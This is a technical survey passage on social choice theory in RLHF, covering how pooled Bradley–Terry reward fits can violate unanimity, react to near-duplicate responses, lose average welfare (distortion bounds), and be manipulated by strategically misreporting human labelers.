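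In the six-option example, the groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs. The 60% group's weights would put P ahead of R by 5, giving an average loss of 2.01 on that pair, compared with 0.69 for a tie. So the fitted weights are small and mainly balance the disputed pairs. R and R′ differ too little in their features to influence the result much. With free scores, the fit could raise R′ above R without changing the gaps between the other options.

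### Larger models and better-spread comparisons

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for utilities that are polynomials in the features, whatever the maximum degree. They also prove it for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable bound on the network's parameters. In both cases, unanimity can fail with only two features and three contributors.

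Their proofs place enough options to use up the model's flexibility and then split one option into two near-copies. This takes eight options for a quadratic function. The theorems therefore show that for each size of model there is a dataset on which it fails. They don't show that every model fails on the same dataset, since a large enough model could give each option in a fixed dataset its own score.

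Changing the data can work better. Each comparison has a direction and a length, which come from subtracting one option's features from the other's. The direction determines which option each contributor prefers, while the length affects how much the comparison influences the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons have equal lengths and cover all directions evenly, and at least two contributors' weights point in different directions. This holds even for pairs that nobody has compared.

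Under these conditions, a contributor's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and the contributor's own weights. Suppose the fit reversed a unanimous preference. The analyst could then turn the fitted weights towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing their size, and reduce the angle to every contributor's weights. This would lower everyone's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

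Evenly spaced directions are not enough if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Developers can fix the lengths by dividing each difference in features by its length before fitting. Covering all directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many a real dataset would need.

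The fit can still violate pairwise majority consistency when the data are perfectly spread, but this property may not always be desirable. With two types of contributor, it would make the fitted weights jump from one type's weights to the other's when the first type's share passed one half. A developer might reasonably prefer a gradual change.

### Rules that enforce agreement

Another approach is to take majority labels before fitting. Micha and co-authors show that this guarantees pairwise majority consistency in the linear model, but not unanimity. They prove that no rule in this model can guarantee unanimity if it uses only which option wins each majority vote. Such a rule can't distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one. When no weights reproduce all the majority preferences, it has to reverse at least one, which could be one that everyone shares. With free scores, the Copeland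 rule uses the same information but respects unanimity, because it can output any ranking.

Other familiar rules also lose properties in the linear model. For example, the Kemeny rule ordinarily respects unanimity, but it can fail to when restricted to rankings that some set of weights can produce.

Micha and co-authors therefore designed a version of the Copeland rule that treats unanimous preferences as constraints. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it goes through the remaining options from most majority wins to fewest, and picks the first that some set of weights can place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference.

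This rule guarantees both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. If a majority of contributors rank an option first, the rule does too, and moving a winning option up someone's ranking can't make it lose. The analyst needs only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, not complete rankings. But the rule requires at least one set of weights that respects all the unanimous preferences. Micha and co-authors ensure that such weights exist by assuming that each contributor's ranking comes from the features. If that assumption fails, the rule may return nothing. The rule also selects weights only for the ranking they produce, so the gaps between scores have no clear meaning, although RLHF uses them.

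Nasipuri and colleagues remove the assumption about contributors by letting each option's score depart from the weighted sum by an amount they call *slack*. Suppose three options have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. No weight can put the middle option first, but if the weight is 1, adding slightly more than 1 to that option's score will. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference by a chosen margin, along with the majority preferences that remain after the method handles cycles. The resulting scores always satisfy unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and they put any Condorcet winner first.

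The size of the slack is hard to interpret by itself, because the analyst can make it as small as they like by choosing a smaller margin. More seriously, slack is available only for options in the dataset. A new response has features but no slack, so a deployed model would have to use the weights alone, which don't have the same guarantees. Nasipuri and colleagues' second program therefore also penalises the weights for each comparison they get wrong without the slack.

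They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for group deliberation, in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each topic. Each trial combined 500 topics and used 768 features per statement. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed a preference.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% |
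| Smallest total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

These figures show that a linear Bradley–Terry fit reverses some unanimous preferences in real data, not just in constructed examples. The comparison between methods is less decisive because it measures agreement with the preferences used for fitting, which the linear programs target directly, and doesn't test the weights on new statements.

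### When the features are trained too

Halpern and colleagues note that the linear model matches reward models in which developers train only a final layer on top of a fixed pretrained network. The theorem by Micha and co-authors doesn't apply directly when developers train the whole network.

If the network is flexible enough to score every response in the data independently, the argument for free scores applies and the fit respects unanimity on those responses, but this is not guaranteed for responses outside the data. Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem about neural networks comes closer to full training because the hidden layer learns its own features, but the networks are tiny and start from two fixed inputs. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of any fixed size, the type of network behind current language models.

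Dong and colleagues study training in repeated rounds, with learned features and a response distribution that shifts towards higher-scoring responses after each round. They show that the process can settle only when every response it still produces has the same score. This gives us a reason not to expect joint training to correct aggregation problems automatically, but the result is about prediction loss and cycles and doesn't address unanimity.

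It is therefore not yet known how often fully trained reward models contradict unanimous preferences. Most preference datasets can't be used to find out, because they have only one judgment per comparison. A developer would have to ask several people about the same pairs, then check the model's scores on the pairs where everyone agreed.

### How a duplicate changes the winner

Free scores protect unanimity, but they don't protect the fit from duplicates. Suppose a dataset has four options, A, B, D and E, with all pairs equally common. The comparison shares for A and B are as follows:

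| | Against each other | Against D | Against E | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.683 |

B has the higher Borda score, so the fit ranks it above A. If we add an exact copy of D, with the same share as D against every other option, A's score becomes (0.45 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/4, or 0.7125, and B's becomes (0.55 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9)/4, or 0.6625. A moves ahead, although nobody's opinion has changed. A does better than B against D, while B does better than A against E, and the scores now include A's advantage twice.

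Language models make this problem likely. Halpern and colleagues point out that these models often produce many versions of the same answer that differ in wording, order or length. Paraphrases are harder to identify than exact copies, which are easy to remove.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly the same score and barely changes the scores of all existing responses. "Close enough" means that for any tolerance, however small, there is a distance within which these differences stay within the tolerance. The condition applies when the data give the population's true comparison shares, because otherwise extra judgments on a near-copy might provide useful information. They prove that the standard fit fails this condition, even with a penalty on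 large scores.

### Giving near-copies less importance

Procaccia and colleagues correct the problem by reweighting the loss. They represent each response in the data as a point in a space of possible responses. A response's weight is the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses. Near-copies divide a region between them, so together they have about as much weight as one response would alone.

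For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their importances are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the pair a combined importance of 0.42 and reduces the other two to 0.34 and 0.24. These changes shrink as the copy gets closer to the original.

The new fit ranks responses by a Borda score that weights each opponent by its importance. In the example with A, B, D and E, if all four start with equal importance and D shares its importance with the copy, A's score returns to 0.65 and B's to 0.683. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if each contributor's utility changes gradually with distance, so that nearby responses have similar utilities.

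Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued mentions of food, art and romance. The standard fit gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance, but it favoured art after the researchers added near-copies. The reweighted fit changed little. As the researchers acknowledge, this experiment with one prompt and simulated annotators shows that near-copies can affect a trained network, but not how often they do so in practice.

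The method depends heavily on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that it replaces detecting duplicates with deciding when two responses count as close. Adding "not" to a sentence may barely change its position in the space while reversing its meaning, which would violate the assumption about contributors' utilities. The developer also has to choose the boundaries of the space. An unusual response in an otherwise empty region counts heavily, even if no language model would normally write anything like it.

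Voting theorists define clones differently. Under the definition Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. In the running three-option example, both groups rank C directly below B, so B and C are clones. Tideman's condition requires that removing C not change whether A wins. The standard fit fails this condition because A wins only when C is absent.

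The guarantee for the reweighted fit doesn't cover this case, because C is not a near-copy of B in Procaccia and colleagues' sense. Near-copies have nearly equal utilities, so contributors who answer with Bradley–Terry noise would choose each about half the time, but here everyone prefers B to C. Even if a developer treated B and C as duplicates, giving A an importance of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each, B would still score higher than A, 0.575 to 0.55 (counting an option's comparison with itself as a tie). Splitting importance cancels the effect of an exact copy because the copy and the original tie with each other, whereas B wins every comparison with C.

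## Can average welfare be recovered from pooled comparisons?

Unanimity and independence concern how a rule ranks the options. We can also judge a rule by how well off people are with the option it ranks first. An option's *average welfare* is the mean utility that contributors get from it. A developer might accept a rule that violates Arrow's independence condition if it reliably found the option with the highest average welfare. Pooled comparisons usually don't contain enough information to identify that option, but under some assumptions we can limit how much average welfare is lost by choosing a different one.

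### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known theorem in favour of adding up utilities. It concerns lotteries, such as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each person maximises the expected value of some utility function. He assumed the same of the collective preference. Finally, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective preference must be indifferent too. The collective utility is then a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

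W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

If every person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, the lotteries must have the same collective utility, so collective utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages both each person's expected utility and the collective utility. Only a linear function behaves this way. If the collective preference must also follow unanimous preferences, nobody needs a negative weight.

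The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide their weight by ten, neither their choices nor the collective preference changes. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone decides how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. A person's choices among lotteries can't settle this, because they reveal only how large that person's utility gaps are relative to one another.

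Amartya Sen objected that the sum of utilities might not be a sum of well-being. Suppose a person's well-being is 0, 25 or 100 in three outcomes, and the person is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for the middle outcome must then be halfway between their utilities for the other two. The three utilities could be 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of the well-being levels. If two people are both like this, their total utility is 10 whether each has a well-being of 25 or one has 100 and the other has 0, although total well-being is twice as high in the second case. The collective preference adds up utilities, as the theorem requires, so it is indifferent between these two outcomes and isn't utilitarian about well-being.

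Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for an outcome show how much it matters to them. John Weymark reviewed the debate in 1991 and largely sided with Sen. On his reading, the theorem shows how to represent a collective preference, and it supports utilitarianism only if someone first establishes that these utilities measure well-being.

Recovering average welfare from Bradley–Terry utilities requires a further assumption, because these utilities are estimated from how consistently people choose and involve no lotteries. People who answer carelessly get less weight in a pooled fit. Fitting each person separately and averaging the results doesn't fix this unless the analyst also adjusts for how noisy each person's answers are.

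### Rescaling ratings decides the weights

Ratings may not avoid the problem, even though contributors report numbers directly. Suppose in the three-option example the 60% group rates A, B and C at 1, 0.4 and 0, and the 40% group rates them at 0, 0.3 and 0.2. The second group may care less about the choice, or it may just use less of the scale. An analyst who suspects the latter could stretch each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, or divide them so they add up to 1. Both are standard assumptions in social choice theory.

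| Treatment of the ratings | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as given | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Each person's run from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Each person's add up to 1 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

B overtakes A when each member of the smaller group counts more than three times as much as each member of the larger one. Stretching each person's ratings to a common range puts B ahead, because it multiplies the smaller group's relative weight by 3.3. If each person's ratings are instead made to add up to 1, the multiplier is only 2.8 and A stays ahead. Leaving the ratings alone is also a choice of weights, because it assumes that 0.3 means the same for everyone. A company that merges datasets with different rating scales faces the same choice for each dataset.

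The weights can also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the analyst adds an option D, which the 60% group rates at 0 and the 40% group at −0.7. The smaller group's ratings now span a full unit, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 no longer stretches them. Adding D puts A back in first place, with 0.88 to B's 0.64, even though D is nobody's favourite.

Comparisons don't fix anyone's zero point either, which rules out several alternatives to a weighted sum, such as choosing the option whose worst-off group fares best. Adding 10 to all of one group's utilities changes no comparison, but it can change which group is worst off. A weighted sum still ranks the options the same way, because its value rises by the same amount for every option. Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that only a weighted sum (possibly plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set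 of utilities consistent with the comparisons. They favour equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification, but acknowledge that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### The same rankings, different welfare

Suppose we settle these questions and agree that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1. Rankings still don't determine which option has the highest average welfare, as the earlier example with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 showed. The table gives two sets of utilities on this scale.

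| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: the 60% group | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First set: the 40% group | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| First set: average | 0.60 | **0.94** | 0.08 |
| Second set: the 60% group | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second set: the 40% group | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second set: average | **0.60** | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Each person ranks the options in the same order in both sets, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer for both.

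Inconsistent answers provide some of the missing information about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose each person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how sharply choices follow utilities. This β is unrelated to the earlier one, which set the strength of training. At β = 5, a person with a utility gap of 1 picks the better option 99.3% of the time, and a person with a gap of 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks B first for the first set and A first for the second, which is correct both times. At β = 20, people with a gap of 0.1 pick the better option 88% of the time, and the fit ranks B first for both sets, because more consistent choices reveal less about the strength of preferences.

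Even with noisy answers and unlimited data, the comparison shares don't determine average welfare. Suppose β is 5, 20% of people have a utility for x that is 1 higher than for y, and the other 80% prefer y by 0.1. The share choosing x is

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

An indifferent population would also split evenly, but here x has the higher average welfare, by 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. The 20% feel ten times as strongly as the others, but each one's choice probability is only about four times as far from one half (49 percentage points compared with 12).

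If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the utility gap, a preference ten times as strong would move them ten times as far, and the share of people choosing an option would reveal the average gap. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for any other relationship, even with one prompt and two responses. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two options and two types of person, no method can learn the order of average welfare from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown this for people who always choose consistently, and Procaccia and colleagues for the Bradley–Terry model.

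### Distortion

A rule that can't find the best option might still find a reasonably good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by a method's *distortion*, which is the highest achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method delivers. They take the worst case over all populations as the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means some population gets only a third of the welfare it could have had. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same β.

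Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for people who rank options consistently. In that setting, the best option's average utility can exceed the Borda winner's by any factor. In the three-option example, suppose the 60% group's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.01 and 0, and the 40% group's are 0, 0.01 and 0.005. Borda picks B, with an average of 0.01, although A's average is 0.6, which is 60 times as high. Replacing 0.01 and 0.005 with proportionally smaller numbers would make the ratio larger.

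Noisy choices prevent this, because weak preferences then produce nearly even splits. To see how, consider a person whose utility for x is higher than for y by d. As d rises from 0 to 1, σ(βd) − 1/2 rises from 0 along a curve that gradually flattens. The curve lies below its tangent at 0, which has slope s = β/4, and above the straight line between its endpoints, which has slope c = σ(β) − 1/2:

c·d ≤ σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ s·d

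If the person prefers y, the same bounds apply with the signs reversed. Since c is no larger than s and utilities are never negative, both cases give

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ s·u(x) − c·u(y)

Averaging over everyone turns the left side into x's comparison share and the right side into average welfare:

p(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ s·W(x) − c·W(y)

Swapping x and y gives a bound in the other direction:

p(x,y) − 1/2 ≥ c·W(x) − s·W(y)

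If x wins at least half its comparisons with y, the first bound implies that W(y) is at most K times W(x), where

K = s/c = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, s is 1.25, c is 0.493 and K is about 2.5. A Condorcet winner wins at least half its comparisons with every option, including the one with the highest average welfare, so choosing it never loses more than a factor of K. (Maximal lotteries extend this guarantee to populations without a Condorcet winner.)

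### The loss that no rule can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below K when there are many options. Their proof builds on the 20–80 example above. Suppose there are 100 options and β is 5. About 20% of people assign a utility of 1 to one special option and 0 to every other option. The remaining 80% assign 0 to the special option and 0.1 to each of the others.

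Every comparison that includes the special option splits evenly, for the reason given above, and every other comparison does too, because each person values the two options equally. The data therefore look like fair coin flips whichever option is special. Any rule for choosing an option from these data must pick some option at most 1% of the time. If that option is the special one, the rule almost always misses an option whose average welfare is about 2.5 times that of the others (0.199 versus 0.080).

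Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't help by itself. Call an option a *Condorcet loser* if it loses to every other option by majority. With two or more comparisons per person, the bound still applies to any rule that picks a Condorcet loser with probability at most one divided by the number of options. The Borda count and most rules that people consider sensible meet this condition. Gölz and colleagues prove the bound for these rules by making the majority's 0.1 slightly larger, which turns the special option into a Condorcet loser.

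The ratio makes this loss look more serious than it is in absolute terms. A factor of 2.5 is a difference of only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority's utility is 0.01 instead of 0.1, a minority of just 2.5% balances the comparisons, and the difference falls to 0.015 while the ratio rises slightly. Distortion also depends on where the scale's zero is, which comparisons don't determine.

### How much the Borda count can lose

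Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of the Borda count, and so of an unconstrained Bradley–Terry fit with free scores, is at most K². Let b be the Borda winner, x* the option with the highest average welfare, and M the average welfare of the opponents in the data. Averaging the two bounds above over all opponents gives

Borda score of b − 1/2 ≤ s·W(b) − c·M

Borda score of x* − 1/2 ≥ c·W(x*) − s·M

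Since b has at least as high a Borda score as x*, these combine to give

c·W(x*) ≤ s·W(b) + (s − c)·M

We still need an upper bound on M. Borda scores average one half over the opponents, so b's score is at least one half, and the first inequality then gives M ≤ K·W(b). Substituting this bound and using cK = s, we find that the right-hand side is at most sK·W(b). Dividing by c gives W(x*) ≤ K²·W(b).

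| β | How often people pick an option that is better by 1 | Lower bound for any rule (K) | Upper bound for Borda (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The squared bound may overstate Borda's worst case. The worst populations that Gölz and colleagues construct for Borda give a distortion of about 3.5 at β = 5, and roughly β when β is large, so the true worst-case distortion at β = 5 is between 3.5 and 6.4. Borda still does worse than the best possible rule at every β.

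Noise makes each answer less informative, so the table does not show that noisier contributors are better. At β = 1, a gap of 0.1 moves a comparison share by only 2.5 percentage points, so an analyst needs far more data to detect it.

Measured losses can be much smaller than these bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and kept other ratings aside to measure welfare. They learned a single maximal lottery for everyone and compared each group's welfare with what its own best fixed choice would have given. For the group that fared worst, the distortion averaged 1.28, and it fell to 1.08 when the method could serve different coffees to different groups. However, choosing between four coffees is much easier than choosing between a language model's responses.

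### When the model must stay near a reference

Gölz and colleagues also study RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, or *reference model*. They treat the penalty as a limit on *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the reference model's. They prove that under this limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Their example, shown here for β = 5, has three types of response.

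| Response | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average welfare | Share against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Z is by far the best response. X is much better than Y on average and wins 71% of their direct comparisons, but Y does slightly better than X against Z because a small minority love Y. If Z appears in the data more than about 110 times as often as X or Y, comparisons with Z dominate the Borda scores of X and Y, so the fit ranks Y above X.

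This would be harmless if the model could produce Z. But suppose the reference model splits its responses evenly between X and Y and almost never gives Z. Making such a rare response common would take more divergence from the reference model than is allowed, so training can only shift the model between X and Y. RLHF shifts it to Y, although X's average welfare is 6.5 times Y's.

The loss grows quickly because very few people choose X or Y over Z when β is large, so a tiny minority can decide which of the two does better. At β = 10, with the majority's utility for X set to 0.1, one person in 5,000 is enough to put Y ahead, even though X is 500 times better than Y on average. This example also requires Z to be about 21,000 times as common in the data as X or Y, while being almost absent from the reference model's output.

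Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model's output. They study RLHF with limits on how extreme the scores can be. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times B, where B is an upper limit on the absolute log ratio between any response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the reference model's output. When the two distributions match, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is a good reason for developers to collect comparisons between responses from the model they are about to train rather than reuse an old dataset from a different model.

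Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited at any β if some pairings appear more often than they would if both options were drawn independently. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit, deliberately compares new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model could therefore be less useful to users on average than a lower-ranked one, although the theorem doesn't show that this has happened.

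### What richer data recover

An analyst with many repeated answers from each person could fit each person's utilities separately and average them. If the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a shared noise scale, this recovers the order of average welfare exactly. Researchers have looked for ways to get similar results from much less data.

Shirali and colleagues show that unanimous panels are enough. Suppose there are several equally common types of person, and a panel with one member of each type judges x against y. If the members answer independently with Bradley–Terry noise, then

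P(all choose x) / P(all choose y) = e^(sum of the members' utility gaps)

For example, suppose one member's utility for x is 2 higher than for y and another's is 1 lower. Both choose x with probability 0.881 × 0.269 = 0.237, and both choose y with probability 0.119 × 0.731 = 0.087. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.72, and its logarithm is 1, the sum of the two members' utility differences, 2 and −1. The log odds of the ordinary pooled share would be only about 0.3. Fitting the model to unanimous verdicts alone therefore recovers average welfare.

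The drawback is that the method wastes every split verdict, and ten indifferent members would agree only once in 512 attempts on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the best policy must discard every split verdict. They tested the method on chatbot data relabeled with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model matched average welfare on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts matched it on 93.9%. The improvement is modest, and the experiment kept sampling until each panel agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

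Two answers from the same person are much easier to collect. Shirali and colleagues use them to estimate how much the utility gap for each pair of options varies between people, which the usual kinds of estimator can't do with anonymous data. They then correct the fit for that variation. The correction is approximate, but in a simulation with three types of people it moved the trained policy closer to the one that maximises average welfare.

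Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, find that one comparison per person is enough under stronger assumptions. In addition to the linear social choice model, they assume that each person's list of weights has length 1 and that the analyst can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any chosen direction. Suppose there are two features and each person judges one pair whose features differ in a random direction. For each answer, the analyst subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen one's and scales the difference to length 1. Among people with the same weights, these differences spread evenly over a half circle centred on those weights, so their average points in the direction of the weights and has length of about 0.64. The average over the whole population is therefore about 0.64 times the population's average weights, which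 is enough to find the option with the highest average welfare.

This is consistent with the impossibility results because assuming equal lengths fixes everyone's scale in advance. Someone who cares ten times as much as others about every choice is still assigned the same length. The assumption has the same effect as rescaling ratings to a common range.

One comparison per person still can't show how unequally people fare. Suppose half of one population has weights (1, 0) and half has (−1, 0), while half of a second population has (0, 1) and half has (0, −1). Every comparison splits evenly in both populations. But an option with features (1, 0) gives people in the first population utilities of 1 or −1, and everyone in the second a utility of 0. Two comparisons per person can distinguish the populations. If the differences in features point along (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), everyone in the first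 population answers both questions the same way, and everyone in the second gives opposite answers. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, as is one comparison in which people also say whether their preference is strong. A developer who knows this distribution could choose to avoid options that help some people at others' expense.

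Choices among three options also show how one person's preferences fit together. An earlier example had one population split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and another between B, A, C and C, A, B. In both populations, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. But if each person picks a favourite from all three, nobody in the first population picks B and nobody in the second picks A. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that two-way comparisons can't identify people's hidden preferences when each person supplies limited data, however many people there are. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete. Their model combines utilities based on features with Bradley–Terry noise. Ge and colleagues' more optimistic result for pairs relies on weight vectors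 of equal length and comparisons in every direction.

Without noise or an assumption like equal lengths, three-way choices still don't reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another. The two sets of utilities in the three-option example produce the same rankings, so they also produce the same favourites from any list.

Response times might help recover average welfare, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Halpern and colleagues list Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, among recent work on response times. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. Stronger preferences make the evidence build up faster, so response times carry information about preference strength. The resulting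 choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model adds information about time without changing the choice probabilities.

In the 100-option example, comparisons that include the special option would take about 14% less time on average than the others, because the minority who love it decide quickly. The analyst could then use response times to identify this option, which choices alone don't distinguish from the rest. This works if everyone has the same threshold and spends the same time reading. If the minority were more cautious than the majority, their answers would take longer and their preferences would look weaker than they are.

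## When does misreporting pay, and can a mechanism prevent it?

The welfare guarantees for the Borda count and other rules assume that contributors answer honestly. In the three-option example, the 60% group has a reason to lie, because it prefers A but the fit ranks options by Borda score and puts B first. Its members can get A by claiming to rank the options A, C, B. They need to lie about only one pair, choosing C over B whenever they compare the two.

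| The 60% group reports | The 40% group reports | A's score | B's score | C's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A (honest) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |
| A, B, C (honest) | C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |

If the 40% group responds by misreporting its own ranking as C, B, A, then C wins, although everyone prefers B to C. With free scores, the fit preserves every unanimous preference that appears in the reports, but it can't recover one that people misreport.

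This outcome is not an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The majority would do better by reporting honestly again, which makes A win. The minority would then do better by being honest too, which makes B win again and restores the majority's original reason to lie. If each group acts as a bloc, no pair of reports is stable, because the majority can always make A win if it knows the minority's report, and the minority can always prevent that if it knows the majority's.

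A overtakes B once more than a third of the 60% group (a fifth of all contributors) misreport their ranking as A, C, B. In a pool of 40 people, nine of the 24 who prefer A are enough.

People can also gain influence without reversing any answer. Someone who would honestly pick A over B 60% of the time can pick A every time and so count for more in the fit.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the problem extends beyond the Borda count. Their theorem concerns rules that take everyone's ranking and return one winner. Such a rule is *strategyproof* if no contributor can get a result they like better by misreporting. They showed that if a strategyproof rule accepts every possible combination of rankings and can return at least three different options, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

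Gibbard's proof uses Arrow's theorem. For each pair of options, he moves both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeps each person's order between them, and checks which one wins. The results for all pairs form a collective ranking. If the rule is strategyproof, this ranking meets Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, so it must have a dictator, and that person also dictates the winner.

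A reward model returns scores instead of a winner, but the theorem still applies to the whole procedure if the developer ends up with the highest-scoring response. The theorem guarantees only that, under any rule that isn't a dictatorship, there is at least one combination of people's preferences where someone could gain by lying. It doesn't show how often such cases occur.

Relaxing any of these conditions may allow a strategyproof mechanism. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. With more, a designer can restrict the preferences that people may report, let chance decide part of the result, or charge people money.

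Chance alone is of limited help. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses rankings and chance must be a random mixture of rules that each either depend on one person's ranking or choose between two fixed options. If the rule must also respect unanimity, it has to be a *random dictatorship*, which draws one contributor with probabilities fixed in advance and returns that person's favourite.

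### Who would bother to lie?

A contributor can gain from a lie only if they care about the result, have enough influence to change it, and have some idea of what others will report. In the example, the majority has to know that B is A's main rival, and its lie fails if the minority anticipates it.

Paid raters probably have the least motive to misreport, since they usually work to a company's instructions and their pay doesn't depend on how the model turns out. Some may not be attached to their answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People who don't notice that their answer has changed are unlikely to be misreporting strategically. But this finding doesn't cover raters who care deeply about a topic, and one such rater in a pool of 40 supplies 2.5% of the judgments.

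Users have more at stake in the result, but there are so many of them that each has little influence alone. Interest groups can overcome this by coordinating their members. Standard checks would also struggle to detect an organized campaign. In Wu's tests on reward models, halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, but this barely changed the usual measure of accuracy.

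Companies have the strongest motive to manipulate rankings of their own products. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only its best-scoring variant benefits from luck as well as quality, even if every vote is honest.

### What one strategic labeler can do

A single liar can do more damage when the developer fits each person's utilities separately and adds them up. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such methods, with each labeler's utility a weighted sum of features.

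Their simplest example has two labelers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response a has features (0.5, 0.5) and response b has (0.75, 0). If both labelers report honestly, a's total utility is 1 and b's is 0.75, so a wins and each labeler gets 0.5. If the first labeler instead reports weights of (1, −1), pretending to dislike what the second one values, a's reported total falls to 0.5 and b wins with 0.75. The first labeler then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

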